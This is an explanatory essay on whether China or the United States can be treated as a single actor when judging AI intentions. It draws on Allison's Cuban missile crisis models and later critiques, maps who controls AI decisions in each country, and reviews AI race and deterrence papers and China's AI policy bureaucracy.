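# Treating China or the United States as a Single Actor When Judging Its AI Intentions

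## What it means to treat a country as one actor

Writing about advanced artificial intelligence often includes sentences like "China intends to win the AI race" or "Washington intends to keep its lead." Such sentences describe a country as if it were one person with one set of aims and one will. Political scientists call a country treated this way a unitary actor, and they have argued since the 1960s over how distorting this is. Much of that argument concerns the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but it bears directly on how people judge a rival's plans for AI.

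Anyone who writes the sentence about China is claiming that China has one will on the matter, that the writer knows whose will it is, and that China's actions will follow from it. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Officials in Beijing may all want strong AI and still disagree about whether there is a race, or what would count as winning it. A writer may have mistaken one ministry's plan for the leader's. And the leader may intend exactly what the writer describes while the ministries, laboratories and companies below keep doing something else.

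Each country's name covers many people and institutions. China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the corresponding government bodies. Xi Jinping leads the Party, whose top body is the Politburo Standing Committee. The State Council runs the ministries, including those for industry, science, commerce and foreign affairs, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, and the Ministry of State Security handles civilian intelligence. In the United States, the actors include President Donald Trump and the White House staff, the departments of State, Commerce and Defense, the intelligence agencies, Congress, the courts and the state governments. Both countries also have frontier firms, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These include OpenAI, Anthropic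 and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. Both countries also have scientists who work for the firms, the universities or the state.

An intention is what an actor plans to do, as distinct from what it can do. The political scientist Robert Jervis defined intentions more loosely in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), as the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future situations. He added that these are seldom worked-out plans, and that an actor may not know how it would act. So the question "what does China intend?" may have no answer yet, even in Xi's office. A faction is a group inside a country's leadership, bureaucracy, armed forces, industry or science that wants a different policy from others there. It need not be organised, and its members may share everyone else's aims and disagree only about how to achieve them.

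### One blockade, three explanations

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the ExCom, and after a week of argument announced a naval blockade of the island. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a paper that grew into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), gives three explanations for the choice of a blockade, each based on a different model of what a government is.

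Allison thought that nearly everyone who writes on foreign affairs habitually uses the rational actor model. The analyst starts from what a nation did and infers its goal by showing that the act was the best way to achieve it. In this account of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States weighed six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missiles alone, and a blockade. An invasion would have sent American troops against 20,000 Soviet soldiers. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some of the missiles. The United States chose the blockade because it was firm without being an attack. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in waters where the US Navy had no equal, and it kept heavier measures in reserve.

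An analyst who uses the model of organisational routine looks instead at which organisations carried out the act and what procedures they already had. On this view, leaders can disturb large organisations but cannot steer them closely, and the best forecast of what a government will do tomorrow is what its organisations are doing today. This gives a different explanation of the blockade. Kennedy had wanted the surgical strike, but the Air Force told him it could promise at most 90 per cent success. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and were thinking of a much larger attack of some 500 sorties. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike went back on the list of options, but by then the blockade was in force.

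Routine also shaped the blockade. Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the place and time of the first boarding that the ships had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out. He admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative, and it is weak evidence that the Navy defied a president. There is better evidence that when the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the chief of naval operations waved the manual of regulations at him.

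Allison's remaining model is bargaining among officials. The analyst asks who took part, how each saw the problem, and how much influence each had. Kennedy had spent September fending off Republican attacks over Cuba before the congressional elections, and had publicly committed himself to act if offensive missiles appeared, so he could not accept doing nothing. McNamara thought at first that the missiles changed little militarily, and fell back on the blockade once he saw that the president wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, opposed an air strike, which he likened to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, sided with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the CIA and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson wanted the air strike. According to Allison, the president cared more about who supported the strike than about their arguments.

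Allison's general propositions include a lesson for anyone judging intentions: "Action does not presuppose intention." Several officials with different purposes can each contribute to a result that none of them would have chosen. In his 1960s example, which is close to the AI case, the Soviet Union was deploying a defence against ballistic missiles while its relations with the United States seemed to be easing. The American president called this a paradox, but it is one only if we assume that one mind chose both. Allison suggested that the Soviet air-defence service kept building because it had the budget and the mandate to do so. A government that calls for AI safety at international meetings while paying for ever larger data centres at home may be deceiving its audience, or its foreign and industry ministries may each be doing their usual work.

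### Why outsiders see more unity than there is

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments systematically see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. The 1968 article had already set out the reasoning. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the internal bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions that went into it, so they construct a rational explanation for the result, even though they know that no such explanation would fit their own government's policies. People also dislike admitting that an incident doesn't fit their theory, so they force it to fit. In addition, a government learns about another mainly from that country's foreign office, and tends to mistake the foreign office's position for the whole government's.

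Most of Jervis's evidence is historical. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured it. Governments that asked German diplomats about Nazi foreign policy often got misleading answers, since many diplomats either did not know Hitler's plans or disliked them.

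Jervis chose these cases to illustrate a hypothesis, and he did not count how often observers make the opposite mistake. Two findings he takes from outside diplomacy are harder to dismiss. In labour disputes, unions and managers each tended to believe, wrongly, that a distant headquarters controlled the other side. In the House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. At least one party was wrong, so many experienced politicians were misjudging colleagues they met every day.

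Jervis's hypothesis applies to China even though its system is more centralised than the American one. The hypothesis concerns the gap between how united a government is and how united it looks from abroad, and that gap is probably widest where officials hide their quarrels best. Chinese observers can also overestimate how united Washington is. Jervis notes that Soviet leaders seemed to believe that nothing their opponents did was accidental, even though they could read a famously quarrelsome American press.

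The error does more harm when combined with another that Jervis describes. People hurt by a foreign act are apt to conclude that hurting them was its purpose. If they also assume that the country has a single will, they take a clumsy move by a local agent or a minor agency as evidence of a national plan. Jervis did not conclude that governments should simply think better of one another, since a government may do well to lean towards suspicion if wrongly trusting a rival would do much more harm than an unnecessary round of arming. That is a reason for cautious policy, but it does not show who ordered the act.

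### The case for the simplification

Kenneth Waltz gave the most principled reason for leaving domestic politics out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no higher authority protects states, so each must look after its own security, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. Economists predict how firms will behave in a competitive market without studying boardroom disputes, and Waltz held that a theory of international politics could treat states the same way. His reasoning suggests that, in AI, China and the United States will each try not to fall far behind the other, whoever governs them. But Waltz set out to explain patterns that recur over long periods, such as states balancing against a stronger one. He said that explaining a particular foreign policy takes a different kind of theory, one that includes domestic politics.

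There is also a practical case for treating a country as one actor, and Allison supplies part of it. He grants that treating nations as individuals is useful shorthand for many purposes. He also admits that an account of bargaining needs testimony from many participants, taken before their memories fade, because documents seldom record the bargaining. An outsider studying a rival's AI policy rarely has such testimony, and a story about hawks and doves pieced together from rumour can easily be worse than a crude assumption that everyone can see.

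Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, attacked Allison's picture of the president as one bargainer among many. The president picks the heads of the departments and can dismiss them, decides whose advice reaches him, and influences the departments' budgets and tasks. Officials also do not reliably defend their departments' interests. The secretary of defence was among the least warlike of the president's advisers during the missile crisis, and in the 1966 and 1967 debates over Vietnam he urged diplomacy while the secretary of state took the military's side. Allison had blamed a ten-day delay in the flight that found the missiles on a struggle between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly it. Krasner attributed five of those days to the struggle and the rest to engine failure and bad weather.

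Krasner also worried, on moral grounds, that if bureaucracies decide policy, voters have no reason to punish anyone and leaders have an excuse for bad policy. The same worry applies to AI, where a leader who benefits from a reckless programme should not be able to blame a ministry for it.

He concedes that bureaucracies do make policy when a president pays no attention, sometimes at cross purposes. He also found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they reach them. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know it had made contact with them, even though the president was giving the crisis nearly all his time. The argument about appointment and dismissal seems to fit any leader with those powers, including Xi, but how closely he controls the Chinese bureaucracy is a question of fact.

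Twenty years later Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argued that Allison had not given the rational actor model a fair test. His rational actor mostly pursues one goal, chooses once, faces no uncertainty and gives little thought to how an opponent will reply. Real strategists have several goals, care about their reputations for years afterwards, and guess at what the other side will do. Nobody should expect so simple a model to do well, and its failures are little evidence of what a better one could explain.

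One of their examples deserves a closer look, because it undercuts a common inference. The United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or hold off. Close inspection makes it better for the Soviets to hold off. If they hold off, the Americans do better to save the expense. Once the Americans relax, the Soviets do better to install, and then close inspection pays again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is one in which each side acts at random with set odds. In Bendor and Hammond's numbers, close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, while casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. The Soviet odds have to leave the Americans indifferent between the two. If *p* is the probability that the Soviets install, that means

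*p* − (1 − *p*) = −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 3/5.

A perfectly united and rational Soviet Union would therefore install missiles with a probability of three in five. Because even a united government may be unpredictable on purpose, erratic behaviour is weak evidence that a government is divided.

Loud disagreement is weak evidence of conflicting aims, because people who share a goal may still quarrel over how to achieve it. Bendor and Hammond think much of the ExCom's argument may have been about means in this way. They argue that a president has to bargain with subordinates, even though he can dismiss them, when they have allies outside the executive, above all in Congress. Subordinates who know more than he does can also influence him in quieter ways, they add. They cite a 1975 test of several models of the presidency, in which Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished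 mainly where the president and his closest aides paid little attention or had no clear preference.

Later work has not shown that the bargaining model explains crises well, and Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) offers new evidence that it fits them badly. Allison revised his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition left some of the old conceptual problems unsolved. Still, the critics mostly show that Allison failed to refute the unitary actor model, which falls short of showing that countries behave like single actors, and Krasner's concession about how decisions get carried out still stands.

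### When the simplification is harmless

The simplification is safest when one person, or a small group that has already agreed, controls the decision and is paying attention to it. By the second week of the Cuban crisis, the decision whether to bomb Cuba was like this, so "the United States chose not to" leaves out very little. The simplification is also safe when every faction would choose the same thing. No major group in Washington or Beijing wants the other side to read its military codes, so a writer can say that China intends to protect them without distinguishing between ministries. Claims about long-run pressure, like Waltz's, can hold despite considerable internal disagreement. So can statements about legal acts, because a treaty binds the state that ratifies it, including the officials who argued against it.

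Treating a country as one actor works less well for matters that leaders leave to others, and for the details and timing of what leaders do decide. Much of what people want to know about AI falls into these categories, such as how strictly an agency enforces an export rule, how carefully a firm tests a model before release, or what an army unit connects a model to. Treating a country as one actor also works less well for negotiations, because each government bargains abroad and at home at the same time, which political scientists call a two-level game.

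A writer can quickly check a sentence about a country's intentions by replacing the country's name with narrower ones. If "Xi intends", "the commerce ministry intends" and "the army intends" all lead to the same forecast, then writing "China intends" doesn't change the forecast. If the forecasts differ, the writer has to say which actor the evidence is about.

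## Choosing whose intentions matter

Which actor's intentions matter depends on the act. Replacing a country's name with narrower ones shows whether the choice of actor changes a forecast, but not which actor to choose. The head of a frontier firm can order a training run without asking the army, but no firm can order a missile strike. It therefore makes sense to identify the act first, then who controls it, and then what those people want.

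### From the act to the people

The first step is to write down the feared or hoped-for act, with a date, precisely enough that someone could later check whether it happened. "China is racing to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) is too vague to check. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the advice that the United States should race, including that another actor, such as China, is racing or probably will. For China, this could mean that Alibaba will start a training run ten times larger than its last one before the end of 2027, or that the Politburo Standing Committee will fund a national AGI programme by then. Different people decide these things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

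Next come four questions about control:

1. **Who can start it?** This includes anyone who could start it without permission.
2. **Who must consent?** Political scientists call a person or body whose consent a policy change requires a veto player. Someone who supplies the money, the chips or a licence can have the same power without any formal vote.
3. **Who carries it out?** These people can delay an order, botch it or go beyond it.
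4. **Who can stop it?** The power to stop something only counts if the person hears about it in time. Congress can end a weapons programme by cutting its budget over several months, but a cyber operation may be over in minutes.

It helps to ask what each of these people wants only after establishing who controls the decisions. Politicians and executives often talk publicly about what they want, but evidence about control is scarce and dull, so an analyst who starts with wants tends to end up studying whoever talks most.

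The table applies the questions to six acts and lists who would likely decide each one. The Chinese entries on military and intelligence matters are the least certain because the Chinese government publishes little about who approves such operations. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Act | Country | Can start it | Must consent | Carries it out | Can stop it |
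|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a much stronger model | US | Heads of a frontier firm | Board and investors; suppliers of chips and power | The firm's researchers | The firm; Congress by law; courts; the president, within limits |
| | China | Heads of a frontier firm or state laboratory | Investors or parent body; suppliers of chips and power; Washington, where the chips need an American export licence | The firm's or laboratory's researchers | The firm or laboratory; the Party leadership, through regulators |
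| Releasing model weights | US | Heads of the firm; an insider or thief | Usually nobody outside the firm | A few engineers | The firm beforehand; nobody once copies spread |
| | China | Heads of the firm; an insider or thief | Regulators, if the firm also offers the model to the public | A few engineers | The firm or regulators beforehand; nobody once copies spread |
| Using AI in an offensive cyber operation | US | Cyber Command or the CIA | The president, or officials to whom the president has delegated the power | Operators in those agencies | The president; the defence secretary; agency heads |
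| | China | Army cyber units; the Ministry of State Security; perhaps contractors | Senior officers or ministry officials; probably Xi for the gravest operations | Operators and contractors | The Central Military Commission or the ministry's leaders, if they know |
| Putting AI into military command | US | A military service or regional command | The defence secretary; Congress, through the budget | Procurement offices, contractors, commanders | The president; the defence secretary; Congress; a supplier that pulls out |
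| | China | An army service or research institute | The Central Military Commission | Army units and defence firms | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs |
| Attacking a rival's AI project | US | The president | In practice nobody else, though Congress claims a say over war | The CIA, Cyber Command or the armed forces | The president |
| | China | Xi | Probably the Central Military Commission or the Standing Committee | The army or the Ministry of State Security | Xi |
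| Keeping a signed limit | US | The president, who signs it | The Senate for a treaty; nobody for a political promise | Commerce Department, firms, armed forces, intelligence agencies | The president, by withdrawing; Congress, by law; any body that cheats |
| | China | Xi and the Standing Committee | The legislature's standing committee for a treaty; nobody outside the leadership for a political promise | Ministries, firms, the army, the Ministry of State Security | The leadership, by withdrawing; any body that cheats |

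In both countries, company leaders are the people most likely to start training a much stronger model. Even in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the pursuit of AGI looks like a bottom-up movement gradually gaining influence among top policymakers. The countries differ more in who can stop a training run. The Party leadership could probably halt one within days, whereas an American president who tried might end up in court.

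China's regulators also have a role in model releases that American regulators lack. Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape* that since 2023 firms have had to file every public-facing model with regulators before launch, and counts more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025. But a filing rule for public services is not quite a rule about publishing weights, and it gives nobody the power to recall weights once they are published.

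Leaders can agree to a limit on AI more easily than they can keep it. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* that Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails". The two presidents could make that promise on their own authority, but if they promised to cap the size of training runs, firms they don't run would also have to comply.

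### What division does to the odds

How many people have to act, and whether one of them is enough, can matter more than what the leader wants. All percentages in the rest of this section are invented.

Suppose three actors in a country could each launch a damaging cyber operation alone this year, and their chances of doing so are 5%, 20% and 5%. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one does. If the leader is one of the 5% actors, a forecaster who considered only the leader would estimate the risk at 5%, less than a fifth of the country's total.

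Suppose that a pause in training needs the leader, the army and the largest firm to cooperate, with chances of 60%, 70% and 90%. The chance that all three cooperate is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 38%, well below the leader's own 60%. Internal division therefore lowers the odds of acts that need everyone, as restraint usually does, and raises the odds of acts that anyone can do alone, such as a leak.

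In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the "unilateralist's curse" to AI development as a whole: because any developer can act alone, the least cautious one settles the outcome for everybody. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 52%. The count is old, and few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier now, but the calculation shows how quickly small chances add up.

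If any two of the three actors could bring about the pause, the same individual chances would make its probability 83% instead of 38%. An analyst therefore learns more by finding out whose objection could block the pause than by refining the estimated chance of the leader's support from 60% to 65%.

These calculations assume that the actors decide independently, so that knowing what one does would not help predict what the others will do. That is rarely true inside a government, where officials read the same intelligence, fear the same rival and watch the same leader. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a frightening AI accident this year. After an accident, the leader, the army and the firm would support a pause with chances of 90%, 95% and 100%. Without one, their chances are 30%, 45% and 80%. Each actor's average chance is the same as before, but the chance that all three agree rises from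 38% to 48%, because an accident would make all of them more likely to support a pause.

The assumption matters much less for acts that one actor can do alone. If three actors have chances of 5%, 20% and 5%, the chance that at least one of them acts is between 20% and 30%, however closely they follow one another. The chance of the pause, which requires joint action, could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A forecast of joint action therefore needs either a reason to believe that the actors move together or apart, or a wide range.

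A strong leader moves both results closer to the single-actor estimate. If a leader who favours the pause can override objections four times in five, the chance of a pause rises from 38% to 56%, close to the leader's own 60%. If the same leader can catch and stop unauthorised cyber operations four times in five, the chance of an operation falls from 28% to about 10%. With complete control, the chances would be 60% and 5%, and treating the country as a single actor would introduce no error.

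This is a numerical version of Krasner's argument about presidents, and it faces the same objection, that a leader can only overrule people whose actions he knows about. Replacing people also takes longer in some jobs than in others. A president or general secretary can dismiss a minister in an afternoon, but nobody can quickly find equally good replacements for a frontier firm's best engineers if they refuse to work on something.

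### How far ahead the forecast looks

For an act expected next month, the current leader and officials matter most, along with whatever they have already set in motion. A firm that will train a large model in the spring ordered its chips some time ago, so those orders may be a better guide than its chief executive's latest interview. Nobody can say who will hold the main posts in ten years, so the better guides to an act that far away are things that outlast people, such as which body controls the budget, what the law requires, and what the armed forces have trained and equipped themselves to do. How much a change of leader would alter policy has to be judged separately for each country.

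A longer horizon also raises the probability. If the 28% chance of a cyber operation applied afresh every year, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 80%. This assumes the odds stay fixed, which they rarely do, but it shows why a forecast without a date has little meaning.

### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to assume that the most quotable faction makes the decisions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot fund or run such a programme. A Chinese analyst could cite the proposal as evidence of what some advisers want, but not as proof of what Washington intends. Companies' statements are just as easy to quote. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined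 to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that companies use such language to escape regulation, so it may be better evidence of their lobbying aims than of either government's plans.

Americans make the same mistake about China. In October 2025, public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the case against a ban. Wu's announcement is close to ideal evidence of what Alibaba will train, because he controls the money. But he does not decide whether the Chinese government would accept a ban, and if it did, Alibaba would probably have to obey.

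Headlines can also mix up governments and companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's state strategy with the ambitions of American companies. Both descriptions may be true, but a fair comparison would set Beijing's policy against Washington's, and Chinese firms against American ones.

The other mistake is to name a faction without showing what it controls. "Hawks in the army want AI in command posts" is nearly useless unless the writer adds which budget, post or veto the hawks hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* does better than most. It traces the belief that the United States must reach AGI before China to particular people in the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and identifies them as White House technology advisers. Those posts show that they had access to the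 president, but to show control, a writer would need to find an order or budget that changed because of their advice and check who holds the posts now.

### How published strategy papers choose

Much recent writing on AI strategy treats "the US" and "China" as two players, each making one choice. Whether this matters depends on what the writers conclude.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the United States and China already deter each other. If one makes a bid for dominance through AI, the other will sabotage the project, and since each expects this, neither should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. The methods of sabotage range from spying and covert tampering with training to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General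 Intelligence*, models the two countries as players in a game and also arrives at mutual sabotage.

At the top of that ladder the single-actor assumption does little harm, because only a national leader is likely to order a strike on a nuclear power's data centres. On the lower rungs, several agencies may be able to act on lesser authority, which makes some sabotage more likely than the leaders' wishes would suggest, and harder for them to signal or call off. The assumption is a larger problem when applied to the country being threatened. Deterrence works by persuading whoever controls a project to stop, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that powerful corporations are financing the leading projects. A threat to Washington may not stop a company that expects the government to protect it. The claim that the standoff is stable therefore depends heavily on the single-actor assumption,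 though the claim that sabotage is possible does not.

They also dismiss a voluntary halt, arguing that militaries want exactly the dangerous capabilities it would forbid. That may be true, but the argument still has to show that the military could overrule a leader who wanted to halt or could run a secret project of its own.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND, are open about the choice. They set aside what firms do and assume that "countries guide these choices". In their simplest model, each country either accelerates or keeps to a safer pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the safer pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either side costs both of them *c* in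 added danger. If both keep to the safer pace, each has an even chance of coming first. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off holding back. When *c* is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint can last, because neither gains by breaking it.

With invented values of *A* − *B* = 10, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 4, the left-hand side is 3, so two governments could hold back together. If two firms make the choice instead, with the same gains but only a quarter of the harm falling on each, *c* is 1 and each firm accelerates whatever the other does, even though the technology is the same. The result in the RAND report therefore depends directly on governments being able to guide their firms. Abraham and colleagues list private firms among the actors that a fuller model should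 include.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. They find that a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence if it rated the harm from losing control highly enough relative to the value of winning safely. How highly depends partly on what the loser of the race gets. If two rivals are evenly matched, a racer's AI carries a 15% risk of disaster, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the loser gets nothing, then under their formula a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once it rates the harm at more than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the threshold drops to about 0.8 times that value.

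Two ministers who both put the cost at 1.2 would therefore disagree about a pause if they disagreed about how badly a victorious rival would treat their country. "The state's" preference is then the view of whichever minister prevails. If the loser gets nothing and the rival is already racing, the threshold rises to about 8.9, so a great deal also depends on who in the rival country can start a race and who can stop one.

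The algebra is sound for any chooser with those preferences. The further claim, that a moratorium may be closer than people think, depends on whose fears are growing. As evidence, Roussel and colleagues cite scientists' open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. Hardly any of the evidence concerns what Xi thinks. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that an American party trying to keep power over a four-year cycle may favour policies that work against the country's long-term interest.

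A writer can also adopt the single-actor assumption for the sake of argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats states as rational actors because advocates of a race do, then argues that even under this assumption a race defeats itself. That criticism stands even if real states are divided. The paper also warns that the company, project leader or security officials who controlled a superintelligence would gain decisive power over their own country. But its conclusion that cooperation between the United States and China is achievable depends on someone in each capital being able to make a firm stop its training runs.

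## Who decides AI policy in China

Xi Jinping has the clearest power of anyone in Beijing to halt a training run. But he doesn't draft licensing rules or review firms' chip orders, and most of the Chinese AI policy that foreigners see comes from officials several levels below him. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, provides a useful map of those levels in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). He warns that turf wars between offices and personalities are "really hard to understand from the outside", and that parts of the map are informed speculation.

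### From Xi down to the ministries

Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee set the direction in broad terms and approve the largest changes. At a Politburo session on 25 April 2025, Xi called for AI to draw on the "new national system", a phrase for pooling the country's resources behind a strategic goal, and warned that AI brings unprecedented risks. Officials then had to work out what each statement required of them.

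Below the Standing Committee are the Party's commissions, each of which brings senior leaders together on one field. The four that matter most for civilian AI cover cyberspace, science and technology, finance and the economy, and foreign affairs. Each commission has an office for its staff work. The Cyberspace Administration is the cyberspace commission's office, and the science ministry has housed the science commission's office since 2023. Both bodies also make AI policy, so the officials who prepare a joint decision may have a stake in it.

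The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the main development plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. Almost all the regulations come from the level below: the ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Sheehan adds that Party committees inside the state bodies hold much of the real power, and that some of the control shown on organisation charts is nominal.

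The table lists the six bodies that matter most outside the army and the security services. Its last column is an inference from what each body does and has done.

| Body | What it controls | Leaders above it | What it tends to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Binding rules on algorithms and generative AI; registration and testing of models before release | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who chairs the cyberspace commission | Control over what people read online; more recently, protection from other AI risks |
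| NDRC | Economic planning; national computing projects; the AI+ plan; coordination between ministries | Vice-premiers He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang; Premier Li Qiang | Growth, wide use of AI and enough computing power |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy; money for major national projects | Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science commission | Scientific breakthroughs and less dependence on foreign technology |
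| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI; technical standards and testing | Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing | AI in factories and strong Chinese suppliers |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy | Xi, who chairs the foreign affairs commission; Wang Yi, who became head of its office in 2023 | A larger Chinese say in international rules |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls | Probably He Lifeng, who leads on economic issues with the United States | Trade, and a hold over technology leaving China |

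These roles have shifted. The science ministry was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan, but it now has little to do with domestic regulation. It led an early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the industry ministry had taken over by the time the final rule came out in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration spent most of the past five years on political content. In the last two, its subordinate bodies have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and the loss of human control. Their 2025 list of such risks now guides new technical standards.

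The NDRC has gained the most influence. According to Sheehan, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the government after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. The government never announced this role. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group to coordinate the policy, but he cannot confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works.

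The NDRC also has several patrons. He Lifeng spent eight years there as vice-chair and then chair, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Ding Xuexiang outranks He and supervises the NDRC within the State Council, and both answer to Li Qiang. These ties might give the NDRC unusual influence, or they might mean that it has to satisfy three people. Sheehan admits to not knowing the net effect. An analyst who infers a ministry's power from its patron's rank is therefore guessing, even with an accurate chart of who reports to whom.

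### Does the bureaucracy still have a say?

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much the bodies below the top leadership shape Chinese policy. The classic account, "fragmented authoritarianism", grew out of *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of how the government made decisions about energy. Chinese ministries and provinces hold the same rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A ministry that needs another's cooperation has to bargain for it or take the dispute to a common superior. The superiors have too many disputes to settle, so they send most of them back down with instructions to find a consensus. Many bodies can therefore block a policy without having a formal veto. Policy moves in small steps, and the people who carry it out can reshape it.

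The opposing view is that this picture no longer holds under Xi. Since taking over in 2012, he has used an anti-corruption campaign to remove powerful officials, turned several temporary Party groups into permanent commissions, and moved decisions from the State Council to the Party. A minister who stalls now risks his career, and a dispute that once would have passed between ministries for years can go to a commission led by Xi or one of his closest allies. The 2023 reform that tied the science ministry to a Party commission fits this view well.

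The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lieberthal and Oksenberg were describing authority below the top leadership, so Xi's dominance of the Politburo is not evidence against their account. The centralisation thesis requires evidence that ministries no longer need one another's agreement, or that top leaders settle their disputes quickly. A strong leader can also intensify competition below him. When Xi gives a broad instruction on AI, every ministry has a reason to present its own programme as the way to carry it out.

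### Cycles of control or a single campaign?

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, trace Chinese AI policy through a cycle. When the leadership feels technologically weak, it loosens the rules and uses technology to drive growth. When it feels strong, it tightens political control. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020, China was catching up. The science ministry led, money poured in, and there was little regulation.
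- From 2020 to late 2022, leaders believed China had largely caught up, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration led a crackdown on technology companies and wrote strict rules on algorithms and deepfakes.
- From late 2022 to early 2025, ChatGPT had shown China to be behind, and growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022. The NDRC rose and the rules softened.
- Since DeepSeek's R1 model came out in early 2025, China has had strong AI companies and a weak economy, and the cycle gives no clear forecast.

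The pattern is plausible, but Singer and Sheehan identified it in hindsight from only four periods. The first period also fits awkwardly. They say that confidence and growth used to move together, yet the economy was growing steadily at around 6.5 per cent while the rules stayed loose. Technological confidence may matter more than growth, or there may just have been little AI to regulate in 2018.

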